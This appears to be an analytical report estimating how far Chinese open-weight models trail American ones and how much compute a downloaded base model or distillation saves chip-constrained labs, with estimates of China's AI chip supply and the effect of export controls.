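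Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, instead chooses the weights in its Intelligence Index by hand. scaling01 calculates that agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58 percent of the index in July, and says the weights did not depend on the difficulty of each test. scaling01 thinks this makes the index a good measure of everyday usefulness but a poor measure of general ability. The measured gap between models depends heavily on the choice of index. Just after its launch, Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the best American models on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary Epoch score.

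### What the indices miss

Developers know the public tests and can train for them. V4-Pro looked about two months behind the frontier on the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported itself, but about eight months behind on CAISI's tests, some of which are secret. The difference comes from particular kinds of task. On a well-known set of graduate-level science questions, V4-Pro scored 90 percent and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91. On a secret test of rewriting command-line programs in another programming language, V4-Pro scored 44 percent and Opus scored 60. *How far behind are open models?* finds the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

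The indices also don't account for how much computing a model uses to reach its score. The commentator thezvi points out in *On Kimi K3* that Moonshot ran all its benchmarks at maximum effort, typically with many more tokens than the leading American models use in similar tests. Running the model this way every day would strain a lab with few chips.

These scores measure finished models, while the compute saving comes from the base model, and this is their most serious limitation for estimating that saving. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of Kimi K3. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) matches both to closed models with similar scores on an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. K3 matched a closed model released in late April, 95 days before Moonshot released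 K3's weights in July. K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, released at the start of September. Moonshot therefore gained more than four months on this scale without a new base model.

### The gaps as they stand

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Every model at the frontier in that period was American. Epoch AI also finds that the most capable open models, most of them Chinese, have trailed closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, published by Tom's Hardware, reports that Mozilla got 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's.

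The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open model on its cyber index, 6 to 7 months behind the frontier in October 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), had reported a gap of 4 to 7 months for two earlier Chinese models, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places Kimi K3 significantly below the newest closed models.

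| Model or group | Measure | Months behind the best closed or American models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models, average since 2023 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 7 | Epoch AI |
| Best open models, average since January 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, April 2026 | CAISI's own tests | 8 | CAISI |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 | scaling01 |
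| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index, preliminary | 4.4 to 5.3 | scaling01 |
| GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Epoch's cyber index | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3.1 | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 5.8 | Raschka |

These gaps mostly measure the distance to closed models, which a constrained actor can't download. The net saving from an American open release depends on the gap between the best American and Chinese open models, which the last two rows show directly.

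### American releases and Chinese labs

On December 3, 2026, Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 points and Ergo, the best American open model, scored 323. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Ergo's level dates from June and K3.1 Pro's from September. K3.1 Pro's weights had been free to download for almost four weeks when Amazon published Ergo's on December 1. A Chinese lab that wants the strongest starting point available therefore gains little or nothing from Ergo, although reproducing Ergo from scratch might take 6 to 10 million H100-hours.

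An earlier American release did no better. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b on August 5, 2025, eleven days after Alibaba released a reasoning version of Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters. In Epoch AI's data, the two models took almost the same training compute, 4.9 × 10^24 and 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, but Qwen scored 145.3 on the Capabilities Index and OpenAI's model scored 139.6. The margins of error overlap slightly, so Qwen's lead isn't certain. Even if the two models were tied, the net saving from OpenAI's would be close to zero.

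Post-training can add months to a score, so these rankings don't prove that Chinese base models are better. Ergo ranks above the original Kimi K3 on Raschka's scale. K3.1 Pro shows that K3's base can support a higher score than Ergo's current one, but nobody has yet had time to find out how much Ergo would improve with more post-training. A Chinese lab might find that Ergo responds better to it, but for now the lab would have to risk chip time to find out, when Moonshot has already published a stronger finished model.

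In 2023, by contrast, Llama led the open models, although it was far from the frontier. SemiAnalysis compared Llama 2 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on four tests, with scores scaled so that the best result at the time was 100. Llama 2 averaged 39.9 and GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 75.7. A Chinese developer without its own base model had no comparable alternative to Llama, so the net saving from using it was close to the gross saving.

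Llama therefore saved Chinese developers most of the compute for a pretraining run, but the runs were small. Training 01.AI's larger Yi model from scratch took roughly a sixteenth of the H100-hours that V4-Pro would take. The share of compute saved fell quickly as Chinese labs trained their own base models. By December 2024, DeepSeek-V3 scored 94.1 on a comparison of the same kind, against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

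Developers elsewhere also changed which models they build on. *Technically* cites figures from the ATOM project, which tracks open models, on developers who made new models from existing ones between late 2023 and March 2026. Qwen accounted for 70 percent of this work, while Llama's share fell from about 40 percent to about 10 percent.

### Russian and Iranian developers

Russian and Iranian developers can download the same models as Chinese labs, but neither country has an equivalent of Moonshot or DeepSeek. Sber comes closest in Russia. Most of the compute these developers save therefore comes from using Chinese releases, as T-Bank did with Qwen. For Iran, this is an inference from which models are available, not from a documented case like T-Bank's.

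The net saving from any single Chinese release is small for Russian developers as well, because other Chinese labs publish models of similar strength. If all Chinese labs stopped publishing, a Russian developer would fall back on Ergo and lose about three months of progress. Before December 1, the fallback would have been weaker. A Russian developer would have to do a whole pretraining run only if it lost both Chinese and American open models. A restriction on American releases alone would have little effect on Russian developers, because they now build on models from Hangzhou and Beijing.

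### Tasks where an American base may still lead

An overall score can hide a lead in one subject, most likely in code. Amazon estimates that Ergo is 19.6 times as compute-efficient as Kimi K2's base on unseen code, while Kimi estimates K3's overall improvement over K2 at about 2.5 times. If the two figures measured the same thing, K3's methods would need nearly eight times as much compute as Amazon's to predict code equally well.

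That would make a large difference. Suppose Amazon trained Ergo on 20 trillion tokens, or 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Matching it on code with K3's methods would take

6.6 × 10^24 × 19.6 ÷ 2.5 = 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP

which is two and a half to five times what Moonshot probably used for K3. The shortfall comes to about 30 to 40 million H100-hours.

This almost certainly overstates the net saving by a wide margin. Each company measured its own model in its own way, and Moonshot's figure isn't specific to code. A lab that wanted better code prediction would also continue training K3 on code, as Cursor did with K2.5, rather than repeat a general training run at several times the size. And according to Franzen, K3.1 Pro made some of its largest gains in coding and debugging, so a weakness in K3's base did not stop Moonshot from building a strong coding model on it. Still, Amazon's figure is the best reason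 to think that an American release could sometimes save a Chinese lab some compute.

Language is a smaller exception, since Llama 3.3 narrowly beat the much smaller Qwen 2.5 on T-Bank's harder test of Russian knowledge. In cybersecurity, the evidence so far favors Chinese models. The best open model on Epoch's cyber index in October, before Ergo, was Chinese.

A model's size may matter more than its subject to a lab with very few chips. Training all of K3's weights takes the memory of about 550 H100s, while Ergo, with 1.1 trillion parameters, would need about 220. Ergo also has fewer active parameters, which halves the arithmetic per token. At 10 percent utilisation, a round of reinforcement learning on 100 billion tokens would take about 150,000 H100-hours on Ergo and 290,000 on K3. Ergo, the American release, would then save the lab 140,000 H100-hours of later training, though no pretraining.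 But DeepSeek-V4-Pro has slightly fewer active parameters than Ergo, so this advantage disappears if V4-Pro is good enough for the lab's purpose.

The comparison changes again for still smaller machines. Tom's Hardware notes that in September the best open model that fitted on one server scored 10 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fitted on one chip scored 23 points below. It mentions a recent model from the American company Thinking Machines, Inkling-Small, whose compressed version runs on a single B300. An actor limited to such machines can't make full use of K3.1 Pro, so K3.1 Pro doesn't reduce the value of a good small American model to that actor.

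### How a base loses value as methods improve

Even without a rival release, a base becomes less valuable with time, because better training methods make it cheaper to reproduce. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every h months, then after t months

effective cost = original cost × 2^(−t/h)

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of h. The researchers collected data on about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, including each model's size, how much text it was trained on and how well it predicted text from Wikipedia and a standard news corpus. They fitted a formula in which a model's error falls as parameters and data grow, and each parameter and token counts for more every year. The yearly improvement gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

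With h rounded to eight months, a base that took 10 million H100-hours to train has an effective cost after one year of

10 million × 2^(−12/8) = 3.5 million H100-hours

Moonshot's figure is newer and gives a similar rate. K2 came out in July 2025 and K3 a year later, so a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency corresponds to a halving time of about nine months.

| Halving time | Where it comes from | After one year | After two years |
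|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | fast end of Ho and colleagues' interval | 1.6 million | 0.25 million |
| 8 months | Ho and colleagues, rounded | 3.5 million | 1.3 million |
| 9.1 months | Moonshot, from K2 to K3 | 4.0 million | 1.6 million |
| 14.3 months | slow end of Ho and colleagues' interval | 5.6 million | 3.1 million |

All these figures are H100-hours for a base that originally took 10 million.

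Ho and colleagues warn against applying their rate to short periods. Their data stop in 2023, they can't separate better methods from better training text, and some innovations help only large models while others help only small ones. They also leave out improvements in post-training, which have mattered a great deal since. Individual labs can move much faster than the average. At a halving time of 8.4 months, a 50-fold reduction would take almost four years, but Magic reported a reduction that large relative to V4-Pro's base model in the same year that DeepSeek released it.

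The formula describes how quickly the base model loses value for a developer that keeps up with new training methods. For a team still using 2024 methods, the base model keeps its value until someone publishes a better one.

Under the formula, a base model keeps about three quarters of its gross value after three months, but its net saving falls to zero as soon as an equally good rival model is released.

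### From months to compute

Ho and colleagues also cite an estimate that the physical compute behind leading models doubled about every six months. Combined with their halving time for methods, that gives a doubling time for effective compute, meaning the compute a model would have needed with unchanged methods:

1 ÷ (1/6 + 1/8.4) = 3.5 months

This allows a rough estimate of how much compute a Chinese lab would save if an American company published its best closed model. K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the frontier on December 3, up from 64 days when Moonshot published its weights. At this rate of growth in effective compute, 93 days correspond to a 1.8-fold increase. K3 took perhaps 9 to 19 million H100-hours to pretrain, so the release would save a lab starting from K3 the 7 to 16 million more, approximately, that it would need to catch up. The estimate attributes the entire difference between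 finished models to pretraining, so it is good only for the order of magnitude. thezvi judges that K3 is further behind in pretraining than in post-training, which would make the true figure higher.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that a 16-fold American lead in compute would imply a gap of about 13 months, but the observed gap is about 6.5 months. At the same rate of 3.5 months per doubling, a 16-fold lead, or four doublings, corresponds to 14 months, so the expected gap is reasonable. The observed gap corresponds to a lead of less than fourfold, so Chinese labs do as well as if they had more than four times their actual compute. Distillation is one possible explanation.

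### How much distillation helps

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether distillation, or anything else, could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Inventing better methods seems unlikely to do so, because the labs with the most compute can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Copying the leaders' methods helps, but the leaders can copy back, and a lab that copies still has to run its own training. Distillation favours the weaker side more clearly. The April 2026 estimate puts its efficiency gain at several-fold, probably less than tenfold.

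Epoch AI acknowledges that the evidence for that estimate is thin. DeepSeek trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on answers from its reasoning model R1. Without those answers, the models would have needed several times as much pretraining to reach the same score on a science test, and hundreds of times as much or more on a mathematics test. The difference between these results suggests that the gain depends partly on the test. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training, so sixfold is an upper limit on what distillation saved. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from. Human judges preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56 percent of the time, but the small models do noticeably worse on tasks that require wide knowledge.

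Smaller student models also learn less. On the science test, R1 scored 71.5 percent, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 percent.

### The dispute over Chinese labs

Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected up to 100 billion tokens that way. The Decoder reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, later accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. Both accusers have an interest in the claim, because Anthropic competes with these companies and the US government restricts Chinese access to chips.

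The Decoder sees Kimi K3's poor results on cyber exploits as support for the claim that it learned from Claude's answers. Claude often refuses to help with hacking, so a model that learned from its answers might well be weak at it. But Kimi K3 could also be weak at hacking because its developer didn't train it for that.

The speed of Chinese labs' progress is equally weak evidence of distillation. scaling01 noticed that Chinese labs have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025, and suggested that large-scale distillation may have begun then. scaling01 also listed other possible explanations, including that the labs trained for the tests in the index, that following is easier than leading, and that the comparison used the two fastest-growing Chinese labs.

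Moonshot instead attributes Kimi K3's 2.5-fold gain to changes in architecture "together with refined training and data recipes". One change affects how the model carries information across a long text, and another affects how it carries information between layers. K3 also uses a smaller fraction of its experts on each token. Moonshot doesn't address distillation in the announcement, and a "data recipe" could include answers from another company's model.

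Moonshot's account can explain much of the progress by itself. K3's pretraining probably used three to seven times as much compute as the original K2's. Combined with a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency, that comes to 8 to 17 times as much effective compute in a year, about the frontier's historical rate of growth. A lab whose effective compute grows that fast needs no outside help to keep pace. thezvi thinks Moonshot learned from Claude but that this is "nothing close to the whole story", and notes that K3's preliminary Epoch score falls exactly on the existing Chinese trend. That seems the most likely reading, and it would mean that distillation, however widespread, did not make K3 an exception to the trend.

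### Why a base and distillation spare different work

Developers who start from a released base model can skip pretraining. They can also replace part of post-training by distilling a stronger model. This mainly saves them the search for good answers in reinforcement learning, because the student model only has to learn to imitate solutions that the stronger model has already found.

According to Epoch AI, 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on that many tokens takes about 700 H100-hours, compared with 3.2 million to pretrain Qwen2.5 at the same size. The 700 hours are enough only because Alibaba had already pretrained the model. The same 4 billion tokens would teach a model with random weights very little, so a lab without a base model can't use distillation to avoid pretraining.

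Distillation does save compute compared with reinforcement learning. Training V4-Pro on 100 billion tokens of another model's answers would take about 27,000 H100-hours, a fifth of the 136,000 needed for V4-Pro to generate that much text itself and learn from it by reinforcement. The true difference is greater, because many of V4-Pro's own attempts would fail.

Distillation has a limit that starting from a released base model doesn't. Epoch AI expects labs to keep needing their own large-scale reinforcement learning, because a model that works through long tasks has to learn from its own mistakes. That training takes chips, and a developer without enough of them can't download the result unless someone else publishes it.

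Developers can also combine the two, as in T-pro 2.0. Anyone with the weights of a strong model can use it as a teacher without an account, and can copy the probability it gives to every possible next token, which conveys more than the finished text. An American open release could therefore be useful to a Chinese lab as a teacher even when the lab has a better base. The benefit would be small while K3.1 Pro is stronger than Ergo and just as free, and a lab with access to Claude would learn more from Claude. But American companies can close accounts or reserve their best models for chosen customers, which makes downloadable teachers more useful to constrained actors.

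## The saving set against a lab's, a state program's and a country's chips

Downloading DeepSeek-V4-Pro saves a developer who relies on public methods about 9 million H100-hours of pretraining. All the AI chips that Chinese organisations own or rent could do that much work in about two hours, while a lab with 750 H100s would need 500 days. How much a release helps therefore depends on how many chips the developer already has. The figure for China is less certain than the lab's because analysts can only estimate how many chips Chinese organisations have, whereas a small lab's chips are easy to count.

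### Counting the supply

One method is to add up the chips from every source. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026, does this for four sources:

| Source of chips | H100-equivalents, central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
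| Remote access (chips rented abroad) | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Legal imports are the most certain, because the sellers are listed companies that report their revenue, but a single news report can change estimates of smuggling. ChinaTalk gave each unknown, such as the number of chips in a shipment, a range of plausible values, drew from those ranges 200,000 times and took the middle result. Its estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 H100-equivalents to 312,000 after news broke of a plot by Supermicro executives to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China.

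Other analysts' estimates of smuggling are higher. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling.

China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) conclude from trade and private data that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power are in China. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 equalled about 1.74 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). At the same ratio, 1.5 gigawatts would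 be about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, three times ChinaTalk's figure for smuggled chips.

Remote access is even harder to estimate because cloud companies don't publish their customer lists. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent commercially. That is a very high upper limit on what Chinese customers could be renting.

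### Working back from demand

A day after its supply count, ChinaTalk published a second estimate based on the work Chinese chips do. Chatbots, business software, video generation, surveillance and other services would keep 237,000 H100-equivalents busy around the clock. Chips that serve users are idle part of the time, so ChinaTalk divided by 55 percent to get 431,000.

For training, ChinaTalk took DeepSeek-V3's disclosed hours, raised them by half in case DeepSeek had understated them, and scaled them up to five large labs, ten mid-sized ones, five state and military-adjacent actors and several kinds of specialised model. The total was 298 million H100-hours a year. If training chips run for four months of the year at 80 percent utilisation, that takes about 128,000 of them. ChinaTalk then assumed that only a fifth of all the chips China has acquired are in use at any moment:

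(431,000 + 128,000) ÷ 0.20 = 2.8 million

The two methods agree almost exactly, but this is weak confirmation because the demand estimate depends heavily on the share of chips assumed to be in use. Assuming 10 percent instead of 20 gives 5.6 million chips, and assuming 30 percent gives 1.9 million. The calculation also seems to count idle time twice, since its 559,000 chips already include idle ones. About 271,000 H100-equivalents are working on a yearly average, and dividing that by 20 percent gives only about 1.4 million. The demand estimate is more useful for its training pool, which suggests that less than 5 percent of the national stock is dedicated to training.

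### Why the later count is higher

In October 2026 the Institute for Progress estimated China's computing power at 4.6 million H100-equivalents and expected it to reach 8.8 million in 2027, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews. The institute counted the same kinds of sources as ChinaTalk, and both put remote access at about 1 million. Their totals differ because ChinaTalk counted 1.8 million inside China and the institute counted 3.6 million.

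Growth probably explains much of the difference. China's AI computing power rose by 146 percent in the year to September 2026, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026). At that rate, 1.8 million H100-equivalents in April would have grown to about 2.8 million by October. Smuggling may account for some of the rest. The Institute for Progress attributes about a fifth of China's supply to smuggled chips, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. A fifth of 4.6 million is about 900,000, twice ChinaTalk's estimate of smuggled chips. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that Chinese firms also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026 that fall just under the export limits. ChinaTalk's April list leaves these out because it covers only data-center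 chips.

Chinese sources use a different unit, the exaflop, which is 10^18 operations per second, or about 1,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak. 24 Chasa puts China's AI computing power at 2,592 exaflops at the end of September, and Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* reports a nearly identical forecast for the year from the research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur. These figures come to about 2.6 million H100-equivalents, or half that if they refer to 8-bit operations.

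The share that comes from remote access has fallen as estimates of the total have risen. It was more than a third in ChinaTalk's April count, nearly a quarter in the Institute for Progress's estimate, and about a fifth in a new model that ChinaTalk published in November.

### Huawei's output

Chinese chipmakers can't yet replace foreign chips on this scale. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the largest of them, to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are much faster, so the totals are equivalent to 880,000 H100s for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's output would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, and no more than 6 percent even at the extremes of Epoch AI's estimates. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates almost the same share for 2026 and 2 percent for 2027, even though it assumes that Huawei makes more chips than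 most analysts expect.

The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Much of Huawei's output in 2026 depends on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled, or on slower substitutes. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's output through 2028.

Even 4 percent of Nvidia's output is a lot of computing power compared with a single training run. Huawei's 2026 chips could do the 9 million H100-hours of V4-Pro's training run in about ten hours, if they ran as efficiently as H100s and all worked on the same job.

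### The same hours on different fleets

The time a download saves is the model's chip-hours divided by the number of chips available. The table assumes that every chip is as efficient as an H100 and is used only for that model.

| Whose chips | H100-equivalents | DeepSeek-V3, 2.788 million hours | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 9.0 million hours | Llama 3.1 405B, 30.84 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's whole stock | 4.6 million | 36 minutes | 2 hours | 6.7 hours |
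| China's training pool | 128,000 | 22 hours | 2.9 days | 10 days |
| Z.ai | 12,300 | 9 days | 30 days | 104 days |
| MiniMax | 8,000 | 14 days | 47 days | 160 days |
| 300 rented servers | 2,400 | 48 days | 156 days | 1.5 years |
| Small cluster | 750 | 155 days | 500 days | 4.7 years |

The figures for Z.ai and MiniMax come from their disclosed spending. At $2 per chip-hour, within the range Denain and Wu use, Z.ai's $216 million bought 108 million chip-hours in a year, equal to 12,300 chips running continuously. MiniMax's $141 million bought about 70 million. Across that price range, pretraining V4-Pro would take Z.ai 23 to 46 days.

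A month's computing is a large part of what such a lab uses for final training runs, because most of its computing goes to experiments. By Denain and Wu's shares, only about 13 million of Z.ai's hours and 16 million of MiniMax's went into final training runs. Pretraining a model like V4-Pro would have used more than half of either amount. These accounts end in 2025 and both companies have probably grown since, so the share would be smaller today.

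80,000 Hours recounts that in 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with the result. At eight chips per server, that is about 2,400 chips, slightly more than DeepSeek used for V3.

A cluster of 750 H100s is about the largest that a data center abroad can provide to Chinese customers without its chip supplier needing a license. A lab with that many chips can work with a model of V4-Pro's class only by downloading one. Training V4-Pro from scratch wouldn't make sense, because by the time the lab finished, better models would have been free to download for a year. But it could download V4-Pro and continue training it on 300 billion tokens in less than five days, or give it a round of reinforcement learning on 100 billion tokens in about eight days.

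These are all gross savings. The small lab depends heavily on having some strong open model, but it usually depends very little on any particular one.

### Why national totals mislead

No Chinese lab can draw on all 4.6 million H100-equivalents, because they are divided among many organisations and, by ChinaTalk's figures, nearly nine in ten of those in use are serving users. The 128,000 in ChinaTalk's training pool are also split among many companies. Hindustan Times reports that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to hold large stockpiles of Nvidia chips and are first in line for the best Chinese ones, while DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai are much worse off. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Reuters report that Z.ai has postponed releases for lack of advanced chips.

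The government also allocates chips inefficiently among companies, according to RAND's *Full Stack* (2025). The paper describes a national network meant to pool computing power from public and private data centers. Such a network could spread many small jobs across the country, but it would help less with a large training run, in which the chips have to exchange results constantly.

Comparisons with the United States also suggest that China's chips are more dispersed. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* puts America's total computing power at six to seven times China's in 2027, unless the US enforces its controls much more strictly. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, the Institute for Progress's estimate of a 16-fold American lead compares only the two countries' leading labs. The two ratios come from different groups and years, so they aren't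 exactly comparable, but they differ enough to suggest that American labs have a larger share of their country's chips.

A large run needs many chips in one place. China has 52 computing centers with more than 10,000 AI chips each, according to 24 Chasa. ChinaTalk's November model counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips as usable for frontier training. Rented chips matter more on that measure, making up about a third of the usable total, or 1.2 million H100-equivalents. In April, ChinaTalk wrote that delays over long distances probably made rented chips unsuitable for large training runs. The November view is more convincing, because chips in a Malaysian data center exchange data with one another, not with Beijing, and engineers had already carried training text there in suitcases.

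The rented chips are no more evenly shared than the others. Three sites in Johor, Malaysia, hold about 94 percent of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. The company that runs the two largest of the three gets 69 percent of its revenue from one customer, which ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance. A start-up in Hangzhou may therefore benefit very little from a million rented H100-equivalents.

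### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

Counting chips in H100-equivalents can understate how useful they are for running finished models. China bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20, a chip the company weakened to comply with the 2023 controls, and these count as only 224,000 H100s. But running a finished model often depends more on memory than on arithmetic, and the H20 has fast memory. ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at that job. The measure is a better guide to training, where the H20 is slow.

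Links between chips matter more in training. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* imagines two countries with 2 million H100-equivalents each. One has 1.55 million chips, many of them the newest, in a few large data centers, and the other has about 7 million weaker chips. The second country must split each job among more chips, so more data has to travel between them, which is much slower than moving it within a chip. Eight of Nvidia's B200s can together read 64 terabytes per second from their own memory but exchange only 14.4 terabytes per second with one another. Huawei tries to compensate with larger systems, one of which joins 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's equivalent. Epoch AI considers this the area where Huawei competes best.

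Epoch AI also judges Huawei's programming tools far less mature than Nvidia's, so counting Huawei's chips in H100-equivalents probably overstates what they achieve in practice. Developers have had little practice with Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* covers 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024, and developers trained more than 90 percent of them on Western hardware.

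These handicaps have little effect on the country's total compute. If Chinese-made chips were only half as useful for training as their rating suggests, ChinaTalk's April total would fall by about 16 percent. But a lab that had only those chips would take twice as long, which would raise the time for V4-Pro from 500 days to 1,000.

### Closed military programs

A military or intelligence program could have access to far fewer chips than its country's total. It can't put secret documents on a rented server in Malaysia, and it may not want them on a commercial cloud at home. In that case, it needs its own chips in its own building and has to buy them discreetly.

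Outsiders know almost nothing about how many chips such programs have. ChinaTalk writes that military use of AI leaves essentially no public trace. It estimates combined demand from military-adjacent work, surveillance and industrial systems at 45,000 H100-equivalents, and calls this the number it trusts least. Its training estimate also assumes five state and military-adjacent actors.

C4ADS, a nonprofit funded mostly by the US government, used purchase records to study how Chinese universities and research institutes, some with ties to defence and intelligence, buy restricted Nvidia chips. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that C4ADS traced 56 chips, worth $1.7 million, through this route between July 2025 and January 2026. If they were all H100s, pretraining V4-Pro on them would take 18 years. But C4ADS counted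 only chips identified in those records, so the total doesn't show how many chips any program has.

A state program with only a few hundred chips would save as much by downloading a model as the small lab does, but it might be able to borrow more chips. Pretraining uses mostly public text, so even a secret program could do it on a civilian cluster and then move the finished weights to a closed facility. Suppose the Chinese government lent a program one of the 52 large centers, with 10,000 chips as fast as Huawei's Ascend 910B, which ChinaTalk rates at a third of an H100. Pretraining V4-Pro there would take just under four months. Downloading the model would save the program those months, and the government wouldn't have to take a large center away from its other users. A program in a country without such centers couldn't borrow one, so a download would save it something closer to the small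 lab's 500 days.

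## Whether tighter chip controls raise or lower the saving

Taking chips away from a lab makes free models already on the internet worth more to it, because a download saves a small lab more time than a large one. But chip controls also affect which models come out next and how much further training a lab can give them, so tighter controls may not always raise the saving.

### What tightening changes

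Tighter chip controls mainly increase the time a lab would need to repeat the training of a released base model. They don't change how much arithmetic that training took. A lab that loses a third of its chips still saves 9 million H100-hours by downloading V4-Pro, but doing that work itself would take 50% longer. If the lab also has to switch to chips with lower utilisation, the work would take more chip-hours too.

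Controls also slow the labs that would otherwise have trained competing base models. If Moonshot and DeepSeek release their models later, the best alternative to a foreign model is older and weaker, so the foreign model's net saving grows. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that limits on remote access would have a major effect on the large pretraining runs behind flagship releases, while curbs on distillation mostly affect the post-training behind smaller updates. If he is right, the November 2026 rule mainly affects pretraining, the stage developers can skip by downloading a released model.

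But a lab with fewer chips can also do less with the model it downloads. Training every weight of a model takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a model with 3 trillion parameters, about the size of Z.ai's next one, needs 48 terabytes, or the memory of 600 H100s. A data center abroad can offer Chinese customers up to 758 H100s before its chip supplier needs a license, which is just about enough for a model of that size. Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. Training every weight of even the smallest of these would take the memory of 1,000 H100s.

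Controls on Chinese labs can also reduce the supply of open models for everyone else, because most of the strong ones are Chinese. The November rule also applies to Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. But Russia's T-Bank needed only about 7,000 H100-hours to train T-pro 2.0 on the text it added, which 758 H100s could do in a little over nine hours. A long delay to the next Qwen model would hurt the bank more than the limit on its own chip rentals.

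### An illustrative lab

The following lab is invented. It has 20,000 H100-equivalents and gives a tenth of their time to final training runs, near the low end of Denain and Wu's estimates. In a year, it has

20,000 × 8,760 × 0.1 = 17.5 million H100-hours

for those runs. A released base that would take 10 million H100-hours to reproduce equals 57 percent of that. If the lab loses half its chips, it has 8.8 million hours left for final runs, and the same base equals 114 percent. Before the loss, the lab could have trained the base itself and had 7.5 million hours to spare. Afterwards, it can't finish the job within a year.

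The lab could give final runs a fifth of its computing time instead of a tenth. That would restore the 17.5 million hours but leave 70 million for experiments, down from 158 million. If the lab downloaded the base model, it would not have to take hours from experiments to make up the shortfall.

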